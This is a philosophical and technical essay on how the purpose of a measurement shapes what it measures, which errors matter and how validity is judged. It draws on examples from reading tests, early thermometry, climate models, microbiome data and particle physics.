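# Goal-relativity of metrics: how the purpose of a measurement shapes what it counts as success

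## What does it mean for a metric to be relative to a goal?

A metric is goal-relative if what it should measure, which of its errors matter, or which results count as success depends on the explanation or decision it serves. The idea appears in many fields, including metrology (the science of measurement), educational testing, software engineering, and AI evaluation. Almost everyone accepts its mild forms. For example, a kitchen scale may be accurate enough for weighing flour but not for a jeweller's work. Philosophers dispute its stronger forms, which hold that the quantity itself depends on what somebody wants to know or do.

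### One reading test, three uses

Suppose a school district gives every ten-year-old the same 60-point reading test. Teachers want to find the pupils who need help, the district office wants to rank its schools, and a researcher wants to know whether a new way of teaching reading works better than the old one.

A reading test meant to find pupils who need help should have plenty of easy items, because a hard item that every struggling reader gets wrong doesn't separate the pupils near the borderline. It should also have different kinds of items, since a teacher who learns only that a child reads badly doesn't know what to do next. *Knowing What Students Know* (2001), a National Research Council report on school testing in the United States, gives a similar example from statistics teaching, where the teacher needs to know that a student confuses conditional with compound probability, not just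 that the student is weak at probability. A test for ranking schools needs items across the whole range of difficulty that aren't tied to one school's textbook. A researcher evaluating a new teaching method needs items that are sensitive to whatever the method should improve but don't simply repeat its exercises.

The uses also differ in how much precision they need. Suppose teachers offer help to every pupil who scores below 25, and luck and tiredness give a pupil's score a standard deviation of 4 points from one sitting to the next. If the errors follow a bell curve, a pupil who would average 27 over many sittings has about a 31% chance of scoring below 25 on the day. The noise is serious for that pupil, but in the average of a school with 100 pupils it shrinks to 4/√100, or 0.4 points, which the district can nearly ignore. Now suppose this year's test is also 3 points too hard for everybody.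 The order of the schools and the gap between the researcher's two groups don't change, because every score drops by the same amount. But the same pupil now has about a 60% chance of scoring below 25.

Errors distort a ranking of schools when they affect some schools more than others, as lax test timing in one building would. The National Research Council warns that a school with higher scores is not necessarily better, because its pupils may have arrived with more skills or it may have more resources.

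What counts as a good result also depends on the goal. For the teachers, it is a list with the right children on it. For the district office, it is a high place in the table, so one school can rise only if another falls. For the researcher, it is a gap between the two groups, regardless of how well they read overall.

One test could probably do all three jobs, though it might do each one less well. The National Research Council holds that, in general, the more purposes an assessment has to serve, the more each purpose suffers, but that this need not be a problem if designers and users recognise the compromise. *Knowing What Students Know*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* that shares its title with the Council's report, claims that an all-purpose assessment meets no specific purpose adequately. The Council's milder view seems closer to the truth, since a long enough test could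 serve both teachers and the district office, although it would take up teaching time.

### The basic vocabulary

A measure is any rule that assigns numbers or ranks to things based on observation, such as the reading test with its marking key. This definition is deliberately loose because philosophers have reached little consensus on how to define measurement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. A metric is a measure that someone uses to compare, judge or decide, so the test becomes a metric when a teacher sets a cutoff score of 25.

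The measurand is the quantity that a measurement is meant to find, as distinct from the reading or score it produces. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines it as the "quantity intended to be measured" in *2.3 measurand*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology. The entry gives the example of a steel rod whose specified length is its length at 20 °C. If the rod is in a room at 23 °C, its length there is not the measurand, and whoever measures it has to correct for the temperature difference.

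The distance is greater with the reading test because nobody can observe reading ability. It is a construct, an attribute that one has to infer from performance. The Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER) gives reading ability as an example of something teachers infer from how a student does on particular tasks.

A proxy is a measure used in place of something that matters but is harder to measure. Testing comprehension takes time, so a school might instead count the words a child reads aloud correctly in one minute. A target is a measure that someone gets a reward for raising, or that developers train a system to raise. If the district pays a bonus to schools whose average word count goes up, that average is a target, and it then tends to become less reliable as a measure. This tendency is called Goodhart's law.

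### Two senses of success

A measurement succeeds when its reading is close enough to the quantity it is meant to measure. A metric also implies what counts as success for the thing measured, such as a pupil scoring above the line, a school ranking near the top, or a method beating its rival. The measurement can succeed when the thing measured does not, as when a test accurately measures a failing school. Or suppose that every pupil scores 60 out of 60. If the aim was for all of them to read texts of this difficulty, the pupils have succeeded, but the test is useless for ranking them.

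A school that calls a test bad because its students scored poorly is confusing the quality of the test with the quality of the results. A ministry makes the same mistake when it takes rising scores as proof that the test is sound. Purpose affects both judgments, but in different ways. How accurate the test must be depends on what decisions will be based on it. Whether it is better to help the weakest readers or raise the average depends on what people value, and improving the test won't settle that question.

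### What a purpose can decide

People who call metrics goal-relative may be making any of three claims, and they often run them together.

In one modest sense, a metric is relative to a goal because the purpose decides which attribute to measure. Software engineers have built a procedure on this idea, the Goal-Question-Metric method. *A Goal Question Metric Approach for Evaluating Security* (2013) describes how engineers state a goal, derive questions that would show whether it has been reached, and only then attach metrics to each question. They must write down the object, the purpose, the quality of interest, the point of view and the setting in a template. Teachers and a district office would fill in nearly every line differently for the same reading test.

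The hard cases are those in which nobody can state the goal. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) lists things that people want from education, including life satisfaction, fitness for the job market, intellectual curiosity and informed citizens. These often conflict, and there may be no single metric that correlates positively with all of them. Someone who firmly believes in objective quantities can still accept all this, because choosing which facts to collect doesn't change the facts.

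Another claim is that purpose determines which errors matter and how much accuracy is enough. Part of this claim appears in metrologists' official vocabulary, where JCGM's *2.34 target measurement uncertainty* defines an upper limit on uncertainty that depends on the intended use of the results. Eurachem's *Setting and using Target Uncertainty in Chemical Measurement* (2015), a guide for analytical laboratories, gives three examples. An assay of a gold alloy needs low uncertainty because gold is expensive. A blood glucose measurement has to be good enough to reveal a departure from healthy values, and a meteorite analysis has to be good enough to distinguish the meteorite's composition from that of other minerals. Philosophers call this adequacy for purpose, meaning that a measure is good enough for a stated use by stated users in stated circumstances.

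If one test has less of every kind of error than another at the same cost, it is at least as good for any purpose. Usually, though, each test is better at something. Compare the noisy reading test, which has a standard deviation of 4 points and no bias, with a steadier one that has a standard deviation of 1 point but is 3 points too hard, which nobody has noticed. The researcher is better off with the steady test. A teacher with few places in the help group is better off with the noisy one, because the steady test puts the pupil at 27, who doesn't need help, below the cutoff 84% of the time, against 31% for the noisy test. A teacher more worried about missing a child in need might still prefer the steady test, because a pupil at 23, who does need help, scores above the cutoff 31% of the time on the noisy test and almost never on the steady one.

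It is contested whether purpose partly determines what the measured quantity is, and some of the evidence that it does is weaker than it looks. The definition of the measurand now includes the word *intended*, and *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* treats this as a real change that requires analysts to think clearly about what they are going to measure and to state it. *Circumveiloped by Obscuritads* (2014), a paper on the interpretation of quantum mechanics, goes further and calls measurement an intentional concept because measuring is acting with a purpose. But a steel rod has one length at 20 °C and another at 23 °C regardless of anyone's purpose, and the intention only determines which length is being measured. Similarly, if a farmer counts sheep in order to sell them and then decides not to sell, the number of sheep stays the same.

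A stronger argument starts from cases in which there seems to be no fact to find until somebody makes a choice. The physicist Ernst Mach noted that the liquids in thermometers expand at different rates, and that the ratio between these rates changes as the temperature rises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mach held that there is no fact about which liquid expands evenly until someone picks a standard liquid, because until then "equal steps of temperature" has no definite meaning. Realists, who hold that measurement estimates properties that exist independently of the people measuring, reply that this view leaves scientific practice unexplained. They ask what scientists would mean by error if there were no true values, and how newer instruments could be more accurate than older ones.

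Even if Mach is right, showing that a measurement depends on convention does not show that it depends on a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* points out that the choice between metres and inches rests on human agreement, which nobody disputes, but no theory of goals follows from that. Conventions support goal-relativity only where a purpose gives a reason to choose one over another. Reading ability may be such a case. A test for finding children who cannot decode words should not count knowledge of the passage's subject as part of reading ability, but a test of who is ready to study history from books probably should. One can conclude that the purpose has helped to define the quantity, or that "reading ability" was always a loose name for two attributes and the purpose has again only selected between them.

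ACER leans towards the view that assessment measures a single quantity. It says educational assessment has one fundamental purpose, to establish where students are in their learning, and the results have many uses. It also grants that the intended use sometimes determines how much diagnostic detail a test needs, so the claim about accuracy holds on this view too.

### Why this does not make metrics arbitrary

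A metric is valid only relative to a goal, but whether it suits a given goal is a matter of fact. The Michigan Assessment Consortium (2017) gives the example of a fractions test, which is valid for finding out which pupils understand fractions. It is invalid as a test of fourth-grade mathematics, because fractions are only a small part of what fourth-graders should know. Anyone can check this by comparing the test with the curriculum, and wanting the test to cover the whole year's work does not make it do so.

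Some measures are so bad that we hardly need to know their purpose to reject them. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay mainly about scores for AI systems, accepts that some scales may serve particular purposes better than others, but rejects the idea that all definitions are equally good. It gives two absurd examples, defining a happy childhood as the dollar value of birthday presents received and musicianship as the speed at which someone can play the notes. The examples fit two readings. These definitions may be bad whatever anyone wants, or everyone who asks about a happy childhood may have a purpose that rules out counting presents.

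### Explanatory purposes

The purposes discussed so far have mostly been practical ones that lead to a decision. Scientists also measure a quantity because a theory uses it to explain something. A psychologist who thinks that poor readers struggle mainly because they decode words slowly will want separate measures of decoding and comprehension, even if no school would act on the difference. Meaningness' *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* uses squid as an example, arguing that it is a mere factoid that today's squid is some percentage bigger than the last one. The size difference starts to matter for science when it is considered alongside a testable theory, such as that cold water produces giant animals by lengthening their lives.

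A measure meant to explain something can fail even when the instrument works perfectly, because the quantity may turn out to explain nothing. The psychologist can be quite wrong about decoding, whereas a district office can hardly be mistaken about wanting to rank its schools. When the theory is good, the quantity serves many decisions at once. Temperature is useful to cooks, doctors and engineers, which may be why it seems to have no purpose behind it. Even so, in a comment on *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a reader questions whether temperature is a good axis for explaining a phase transition. Water boiling in an open pan absorbs a great deal of heat while the thermometer stays near 100 °C.

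### Types of scale

Temperature is also the standard example of how much a number can convey. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales in 1946, and three of his types matter here. An ordinal scale gives only order. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences in number represent equal differences in the thing measured, so a rise from 20 °C to 30 °C is half as large as a rise from 100 °C to 120 °C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, which is needed for "twice as much" to make sense. An object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In kelvin, which starts at absolute zero, their temperatures are about 333 and 303, a difference of 10%. In Fahrenheit they are 140 and 86, which would make the hotter object 1.6 times as hot.

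Stevens distinguished the types of scale by which changes to the numbers lose no information. A ratio scale allows multiplying by any positive constant, as in converting inches to centimetres. An interval scale also allows adding a constant, and an ordinal scale allows any change that keeps the order. Stevens argued that because all such versions of a scale are equally legitimate, one should use only statistics that do not depend on which version one picks. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) sets out this principle.

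This matters for the reading test. Suppose one school has two pupils who score 10 and 50, and another has two who score 27 and 29. The first school has the higher average, 30 against 28. Replacing every score with its square root keeps all four pupils in the same order, but now the second school has the higher average, about 5.3 against 5.1. So if the points are only ordinal, the ranking of schools by average depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The change doesn't affect the teachers, because their cutoff of 25 becomes 5 and the same child falls below it.

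Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to letting the typology decide which statistics to use. They argue that designers of statistical software have revived it without answering its early critics and while ignoring decades of work in data analysis. Schools average test scores, and the averages are often informative. The square-root example doesn't rule out averaging, but it is a reason to check whether a conclusion still holds when the scale changes.

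*general capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* distinguishes two links between a score and what one cares about, one from the measurement to the measurand and another from the measurand to the thing that matters. Fairly loose links are enough to preserve order. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in mathematics and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics. But both links would have to be almost lawlike to show that the first is 50% better. They are nearly that tight in running, because time over a fixed distance is so close to what people mean by speed. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is therefore about half as fast as a professional sprinter.

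## Does what an instrument measures depend on a theory and a purpose?

A stopwatch gives a runner's speed almost directly. With most scientific instruments, scientists infer the quantity they want from something else, such as the height of a column of liquid. This requires a law connecting the two, and laws belong to theories. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen therefore argued in *Modeling and Measurement* (2012) that whether a procedure is a measurement, and what it measures, can in general be answered only relative to a theory.

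Galileo described a way to measure what he took to be nature's resistance to a vacuum. The experimenter fills a cylinder with water, closes it with a piston, turns it upside down and hangs weights from the piston until it pulls away from the water. A few years later Torricelli argued that air has weight and presses on everything, which would mean that the air outside holds the piston up. A physicist who agrees with Torricelli can use the same apparatus, get the same weight, and report it as a measurement of air pressure instead of resistance to a vacuum.

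Galileo and Torricelli disagreed about physics but may have had the same goals, so van Fraassen's argument shows at most that what an instrument measures depends on a theory. To conclude that it also depends on goals, we need the further premise that people choose a theory or standard partly because of what they want to do with it. Early thermometry is a good test of that premise.

### Which thermometer is right?

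Suppose a thermometer maker marks the level of the liquid at the freezing and boiling points of water and divides the distance between the marks into 100 equal steps. Any two thermometers made this way agree at 0 and 100, but they may disagree in between if they contain different liquids. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26, according to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book of that name by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang.

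Finding out which of them is right is harder than it looks. Let X be the temperature and Y the height of the liquid. Getting X from Y requires a function f such that X = f(Y), and dividing the tube into equal steps assumes that f is a straight line. Testing that assumption would require plotting X against Y, but the only way to get values of X is to read them off a thermometer, which already assumes some f. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for law. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic loops and measurement realism*, quotes van Fraassen's remark that before anyone has built a thermometer "there is no thermometer to settle that question".

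In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find true temperatures by calculation. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, mixed without losing heat, should reach a temperature halfway between the two, which is 40 on De Luc's scale, where water boils at 80. In such a mixture the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol thermometer 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2. De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

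The calculation assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, and people with other theories of heat denied this. John Dalton thought that mixing hot and cold water reduced its capacity for heat, so the true temperature of the mixture was above 40. René-Just Haüy had a different theory, which implied that it was below 40. So the missing 1.4 degrees might have come from an error in the mercury thermometer or in De Luc's calculation.

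The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress in the 1840s by asking the easier question of whether thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test because the glass expands too. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of one kind of crystal read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354 °C. Two air thermometers filled to different pressures stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers above 100 °C.

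Regnault's test needs hardly any theory of heat, but it assumes that a real property has only one value in a given situation. According to Chang, neither logic nor experience can prove this. The test can also be inconclusive. If air thermometers had all agreed with one another, and alcohol thermometers had too, but the two types had disagreed, the test would not have shown Regnault which type to trust.

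Regnault's air thermometer contained a mercury thermometer to measure the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes. NYU defends this because the tubes held so little air that an error there hardly affected the final reading. Chang calls the general pattern epistemic iteration, in which people use a flawed standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. The process began with sensation. People noticed that liquids expand when things feel hotter, built instruments on that basis, and then trusted the instruments over their skin when the two conflicted. For instance, a cave is warmer in summer than in winter, though it feels the other way round. Physicists later found a theoretical reason to prefer gases. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that, in ideal-gas theory, the behaviour of a gas has a simple linear relation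 to absolute temperature.

Chang concludes that progress of this kind cannot mean getting closer to the truth about temperature, because nobody can compare the readings with temperature itself. People can check only whether the whole system of theories and instruments has become more coherent and serves their aims better.

The history clearly supports the claim that purpose determines which errors matter. Mercury and air thermometers nearly agree between 0 and 100 °C, so a doctor could ignore Regnault's results, but a chemist working at 350 °C could not. The history gives less support to the claim that purpose helps determine what the quantity is. People moved from mercury to air because they wanted consistency and precision, which nearly everyone who uses a thermometer wants. If the same standard suits every purpose, its dependence on purpose makes no practical difference.

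### Convergence

Isaac accepts this history and draws a realist conclusion from it. On this view, a successful measurement converges, meaning that procedures based on different theoretical assumptions give the same value, and it becomes more precise, meaning that repeated measurements fall closer and closer together.

Isaac's main example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance. Jean Perrin calculated it from Brownian motion, the jittering of small grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan measured the charge of one electron by watching charged oil drops, then divided the charge of a mole of electrons by it. The Brownian motion that Perrin used as evidence was a source of noise for Millikan. Others calculated the constant from the radiation of hot bodies or the blue of the sky. All these methods assume that matter consists of particles, so their agreement can't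 prove that it does. But none of them assumes how many particles there are, and their results for that number agree. Millikan had measured the constant to four significant figures by 1911, and by 2014 physicists had measured it to more than nine.

Scientists can produce this sort of agreement by adjusting their concepts when they are dealing with categories. When astronomers had to decide whether Pluto was a planet, they could redraw the boundary either way. Isaac argues that numbers leave less room for adjustment, because the distance between 44 and 50 is fixed before anyone uses the numbers for temperature. Early investigators of the boiling point of water chose the vessel shape and thermometer position that made the readings steadier. But if no arrangement had given steady readings, a different choice of words would not have made them steady.

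In a similar case from 1837, Claude Pouillet studied a freezing mixture cold enough to solidify mercury. NYU reports that a thermocouple, which converts temperature into electric current, gave about −40.5 °C and that six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of it. The methods were not fully independent, since Pouillet had checked the thermocouple against an air thermometer, but that check did not guarantee that the alcohol thermometers would agree.

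Philosophers who doubt the realist view also point to atomic clocks. The second is defined by a caesium atom at absolute zero, a temperature no laboratory can reach, so physicists use a model to correct what their clocks show. Official world time is a weighted average of many clocks, with more weight given to those that have agreed best with past averages. The philosopher Eran Tal holds that one cannot separate the contributions of people and nature to the resulting stability. Isaac replies that favouring clocks that agree does not make them agree, and that metrologists keep checking the average against caesium.

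Isaac defends the modest claim that successful measurements reveal fixed points in the world, such as the boiling point of water or the freezing point of oxygen, and the pattern of distances between them, whatever theory of heat turns out to be right. This seems safe for the fixed points but less so for the distances. If physicists used the logarithm of absolute temperature as their scale and rewrote their laws to match, every experiment would come out as before, but what we call 50 °C would be 54% of the way from the freezing point of water to its boiling point, not 50%. Their choice of the present scale is a convention, made because it keeps the laws simple.

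Isaac's argument weakens the claim that purpose helps to make the quantity, at least in physics. Once the mole was defined, nobody's interests could have given Avogadro's constant a different value. But Isaac explicitly excludes procedures that only categorize or rank things, so the argument doesn't apply to reading scores if they are ordinal. It also has no bearing on how accurate a measurement needs to be.

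### Adequacy for purpose

Parker's *Model Evaluation* (2020) gives the most careful account of what it means for something to be accurate enough. It is mainly about scientific models, such as computer simulations of the climate, but Parker intends the definitions to cover other tools.

In this account, a purpose is a goal, such as predicting a flood or explaining how a drug works. A tool is adequate for a purpose in a single instance if using it achieves the purpose, so even a poor model can be adequate once, by luck. People usually want to know whether a tool is adequate for a type of use, meaning that it would very likely achieve the purpose whenever a certain kind of user used it in a certain way under certain conditions. Parker's example is a model of storm surges, the rises in sea level that come with hurricanes. The model is adequate if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center,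 following their usual method and with their computers running normally, would very likely be right about whether the sea will pass a dangerous level in the next 48 hours. Some purposes, such as teaching students geography, can be achieved to different degrees. For these, Parker speaks of a tool's fitness, which increases with how much of the purpose the tool can be relied on to achieve.

Adequacy therefore depends jointly on the target, the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal. Regnault's crystal thermometer shows how each can matter.

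- The target matters because the thermometer was wrong by 10.5 degrees at 350 °C but by only 0.4 degrees at 150 °C.
- The goal matters because even at 350 °C it could tell a chemist whether an oil bath was hotter than 300 °C, though not the temperature to within 2 degrees.
- The method matters because a chemist who looked up the error in Regnault's table and subtracted it could get within 2 degrees after all.
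- The user matters because somebody who didn't know what glass the thermometer was made of would not know which correction to subtract.
- The circumstances matter because the correction is no use if the room is too dark to read the scale.

Parker contrasts judging a model by its adequacy for a purpose with judging it by how accurately it represents its target. A perfectly accurate model can be inadequate for explanation if its equations are too complicated for its users to see what explains what. An inaccurate model can still be adequate because its errors cancel out. One cannot judge adequacy one component at a time, as one can accuracy, because a large error in one component may do no harm if another compensates, or if the user corrects the final result, as weather forecasters do when they adjust for a known bias.

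Accuracy and adequacy for a purpose also call for different tests. An accurate representation should match good observations wherever it is checked. A weather model that is adequate for its purpose may do badly after a small change of method, such as starting it from fewer observations, so good results in one setting are only weak evidence about another. Engineers who want to know how radioactive material would spread from a particular reactor can't wait for an accident, so they may test their model on other materials in other places. Success on flat land is little evidence that the model will work for a reactor among hills.

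One objection to judging models by their adequacy for a purpose is that it asks too much, since people often cannot tell whether a model is adequate. The philosopher Joel Katzav has raised this about long-term climate projections and suggests asking only whether a model's results are real possibilities. Parker replies that showing what is possible is also a purpose, just an easier one. Another objection is that the account blames models for people's failings, for example by calling an excellent model inadequate because its user doesn't understand it. Parker answers that the model is inadequate only for that use, and that the remedy may be to train the user.

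A third objection, more important here, is that scientists sometimes just want an accurate description and have no further aim. Parker replies that accurate description can itself be the purpose. That is fair, but if accurate description counts as a purpose, no case of good measurement could be a counterexample to the claim that quality always depends on purpose. This makes the claim less informative than it seemed. It is informative only where two purposes would lead people to judge the same tool differently.

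Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, extend Parker's framework from models to scientific assessment in general. They argue that if assessment aimed only at truth, only signs of truth would be relevant to it. Anyone who thinks that cost or public safety should also count must therefore think that assessment has wider aims. Judging science by its usefulness doesn't permit wishful thinking, because whether a model suits a purpose is still a matter of fact, as it was for the fractions test. If the purpose requires quick answers, a model's speed is evidence that it is adequate.

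So Parker's account strongly supports the claim that purpose determines which errors matter, although on that account other factors also play a part. The account doesn't count against realism about what is measured.

### Data collected for something else

Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, apply the same standard to data. They ask whether people can use the data to achieve their particular aims, and reject the idea that good data simply mirror the world. Suppose a meteorologist estimates annual rainfall by adding up the weekly readings of a rain gauge, but wind carries some rain past the gauge and makes the total 8% too low. The data are adequate for estimating rainfall to within 10% but not to within 5%. If the meteorologist also has wind records and a reliable equation for how much rain the wind carries away, the same readings may be adequate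 for the stricter purpose too.

A second meteorologist who already knew the true rainfall could use the equation in reverse to work out the wind speed from the rain the gauge had missed, which the first meteorologist treats as an error. Both need the equation to get either quantity from the reading, which seems to be van Fraassen's point again. But they accept the same theory, so their purposes decide whether they use the gauge to measure rainfall or wind.

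The Mars rover Curiosity carried accelerometers and gyroscopes to keep its balance and find its way over rough ground, but it had no instrument designed to measure gravity. Kevin Lewis and colleagues used its navigation data to study how Mount Sharp, a mountain five kilometres high inside a crater, had formed. If sediment had once filled the crater to the summit, its weight would have compressed the rock below. They recalibrated the data, corrected them for other influences, and worked out how gravity changed as the rover climbed. They found that the rock was not dense enough to have been buried so deeply.

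Bokulich and Parker call this repurposing. They distinguish it from reuse, in which scientists return to the same data with the same question. Astronomers have reused data on light from the star Gliese 581, changing their methods but not their purpose. They first found three planets, then six after combining two sets of data, and then three again after correcting for noise and for activity on the star.

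Curiosity's data show that the purpose of collecting data doesn't determine what the data can measure. The engineers weren't thinking about the density of rock, but their data contained information about it because gravity had acted on the accelerometers all along. Bokulich and Parker also point out that no purpose could make rain-gauge readings evidence about the mass of a distant asteroid. The Curiosity case supports the claim that purpose selects which attribute to measure, but counts against the stronger claim that purpose makes the attribute what it is.

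Bokulich and Parker also accept that accurate, precise and detailed data can be expected to serve many purposes. This partly supports the view that some measurements are good whatever their purpose. But such data aren't always the best choice. A scientist with a week to answer a question may do better with coarse data than with detailed data that take a month to process.

### Matching the concept, the scale and the procedure

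The examples so far have mostly been physical quantities. In the social sciences and medicine, it is often unclear what the quantity is. *A Theory of Measurement* (Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller, 2016) discusses these fields and divides measurement into three steps: characterising the concept by saying what belongs to it and what doesn't, representing it with a suitable system of numbers or categories, and giving procedures for assigning these to particular cases. A good measure needs all three to fit together, and the purpose may affect any of them.

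The Hamilton scale for depression, a questionnaire of 17 items with a maximum score of 52, may be reliable, but it doesn't match what doctors mean by severe depression. It gives up to 4 points for suicidality, up to 6 for insomnia and up to 4 for fidgeting. A patient who has attempted suicide can therefore get the same score on these items as one who is not suicidal but sleeps badly and fidgets. A sedative might improve the score without doing anything for depression.

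How much a measurement's purpose can affect how a concept is defined depends on the concept. Some concepts, such as age or the mortality rate, are precise, while others, such as health, poverty and quality of life, are loose collections of features with no common core. Bradburn and colleagues call the loose ones *Ballung* concepts, after a German word used by the philosopher Otto Neurath that also describes a sprawling urban area. Which features such a concept includes depends on what people are using it for. Quality of life may mostly concern pain in a trial of a chronic pain treatment, but movement and thinking in a trial for a neurological disease.

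Population health gives the best support for the claim that purpose helps to define the quantity being measured. Suppose one country has less heart disease than another but more depression. Bradburn and colleagues hold that there may be no fact about which population is healthier. Combining the indicators into an index requires someone to choose weights, and the ranking depends on that choice. Isaac's realism doesn't resolve this, because different methods have no value to converge on until someone chooses the weights.

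A realist could reply, as with reading ability, that the purpose only selects which real attributes to measure. Bradburn and colleagues take no side on whether such concepts refer to real features. The reply is persuasive for a single component, such as pain, but not for an index, because the components don't determine their weights. Someone has to decide what the index is for before anyone can calculate it.

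Purpose-built measures can also make studies hard to compare. If the pain trial and the neurology trial define quality of life differently, nobody can compare their quality-of-life scores. Bradburn and colleagues see an ongoing conflict between measures that suit one purpose and measures general enough for knowledge to accumulate.

### When the people who make the data don't use them

The accounts above work best when one person knows both how the data were produced and what they are for. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) argues against Bokulich and Parker that often no one person knows both, and that adequacy for purpose may not be a good standard of evaluation when different people generate and use the data. Wallis's example is microbiome bioinformatics, in which software identifies the microbes in a sample from fragments of DNA.

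The software needs a rule for how much matching DNA counts as evidence of a microbe. *Metagenomics tools employed in microbiome research, 2018-2023, per peer-reviewed publications* (2024) reports that nobody has established a single correct rule and that different tools may make different choices. It was intended to document these choices across the tools in current use but could not, partly because researchers describe their methods inconsistently. *A cost and community perspective on the barriers to microbiome data reuse*, by Kelliher, Ettinger and colleagues, surveyed more than 700 microbiome researchers and found that poor records about the data and difficulties with processing make it harder for many of them to reuse data.

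This creates a problem for both the people who produce data and the people who use it. Suppose a laboratory publishes a list of the microbes in a soil sample. The laboratory can't judge whether the list is adequate for its purpose, because it doesn't know who will use it. A later user who is looking for a rare pathogen knows the purpose but may not know whether the software discarded faint traces.

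Bokulich and Parker's partial answer is that data should come with a record of their original purpose and of everything people have done to them since. They cite an ethnographic study of ecologists who worked with other people's data. The ecologists wanted to know why the data had been collected, because the reason affects which errors the collectors took care to avoid. With such a record, users can judge whether the data are adequate for their purpose, even if the laboratory could not.

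Where there is no record, one can borrow Parker's reply to Katzav and say that the list is still adequate or inadequate for finding the pathogen, even though nobody can tell which. That preserves the claim that the quality of data depends on their use, but it doesn't rescue adequacy as a working standard, which is what Wallis attacks. A laboratory that doesn't know who its users are needs standards it can apply without that knowledge, such as low contamination, repeatable results and full documentation. One can describe these standards as serving many possible purposes at once, but in practice the laboratory will work much like someone who believes that data are good or bad in themselves.

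### What an uncertainty estimate can carry

Beauchemin and Staley (2025), in *Making measurement useful*, note that a measurement depends on the instruments, assumptions and aims of one group of people at one time, yet others use the result for quite different purposes. They argue that physicists make this possible largely by estimating uncertainty, which makes a result less dependent on the context that produced it.

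Their example is the mass of the W boson, a particle that transmits the weak nuclear force. In 2024 the ATLAS collaboration at the Large Hadron Collider reported it as 80,360 ± 16 MeV, a unit of energy that particle physicists also use for mass. To estimate the uncertainty of 16 MeV, ATLAS had to examine its detectors, simulations and theoretical assumptions, and estimate how far each could have shifted the result. Chance variation in the data contributed 9.8 MeV and everything else contributed 12.5 MeV. The combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 15.9 MeV.

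Someone who has never seen the detector can now work out whether the result is useful. Suppose a new theory predicts a mass that differs from the standard theory's prediction by 25 MeV. A measurement could distinguish the two if its uncertainty were 5 MeV, but not if it were 50 MeV. The actual uncertainty is 16 MeV, so the predictions differ by about 1.6 times the uncertainty. That might interest a theorist, but particle physicists usually want a factor of five before they announce a discovery.

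This undermines one version of goal-relativity, on which a result is good only for the purpose that led to it. ATLAS had several purposes, including testing theory, outdoing its rivals and understanding a conflict with an earlier result from the CDF collaboration, but someone can use its result without sharing any of them. This also suggests an answer to Wallis, since people who produce data can state how large their errors might be without knowing who will use the data.

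However, Beauchemin and Staley stress that a result is never entirely free of its context, and that users are themselves responsible for deciding whether it suits their aims. Purpose also affects how much work goes into reducing the uncertainty. ATLAS had already published a mass from the same data in 2018, but reanalyzed them with better methods because the earlier result was not precise enough for what it wanted to know. This strengthens the claim that purpose determines how much accuracy is enough, since an honest estimate of uncertainty lets each user apply a different standard to the same number.

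An uncertainty estimate works so well for the mass of the W boson because everyone who uses the result agrees on what "mass" means. The estimate shows how far a reading may be from the quantity being measured, but not whether that quantity is the one users need. A quality-of-life score might have a very small margin of error and still be useless to a neurologist if its designers were asking about pain.

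## Is validity a property of a test or of the use made of it?

In psychology and education, validity concerns whether a score reflects the right attribute. Specialists in testing disagree about what can be valid. Some hold that a test itself can be valid, because it either measures an attribute such as reading ability or doesn't, however the scores are used. Others hold that only an interpretation or use of the scores can be valid, which makes validity relative to a purpose.

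### From tests to inferences

In 1927 the psychologist Truman Kelley wrote that the problem of validity is whether a test really measures what it "purports to measure". Many test developers of the time cared more about prediction, according to *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* (Hathcoat, 2013). They correlated scores with an outcome, called the criterion, such as later grades or job performance. If the correlation was high, they considered the test valid for that criterion.

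This method works only if the criterion is sound. If a firm checks a test of sales ability against supervisors' ratings, it would need another criterion to check whether the ratings reflect sales ability. Attributes such as anxiety may have no obvious criterion. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that such attributes get their meaning from a network of laws. If a theory implies that anxious people tend to be more depressed and to have lower self-esteem, a test of anxiety gains support when its scores show both correlations. Researchers are then checking an interpretation of the scores, along with the theory behind it. Hathcoat reports broad agreement that nobody has found such networks of laws in psychology or education, but the idea of validating interpretations survived.

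Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, gave the fullest account of the view that validity depends on how test scores are interpreted and used. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations of scores and the actions based on them. Validity in this sense can't belong to the test alone, because scores also depend on who takes the test and in what setting.

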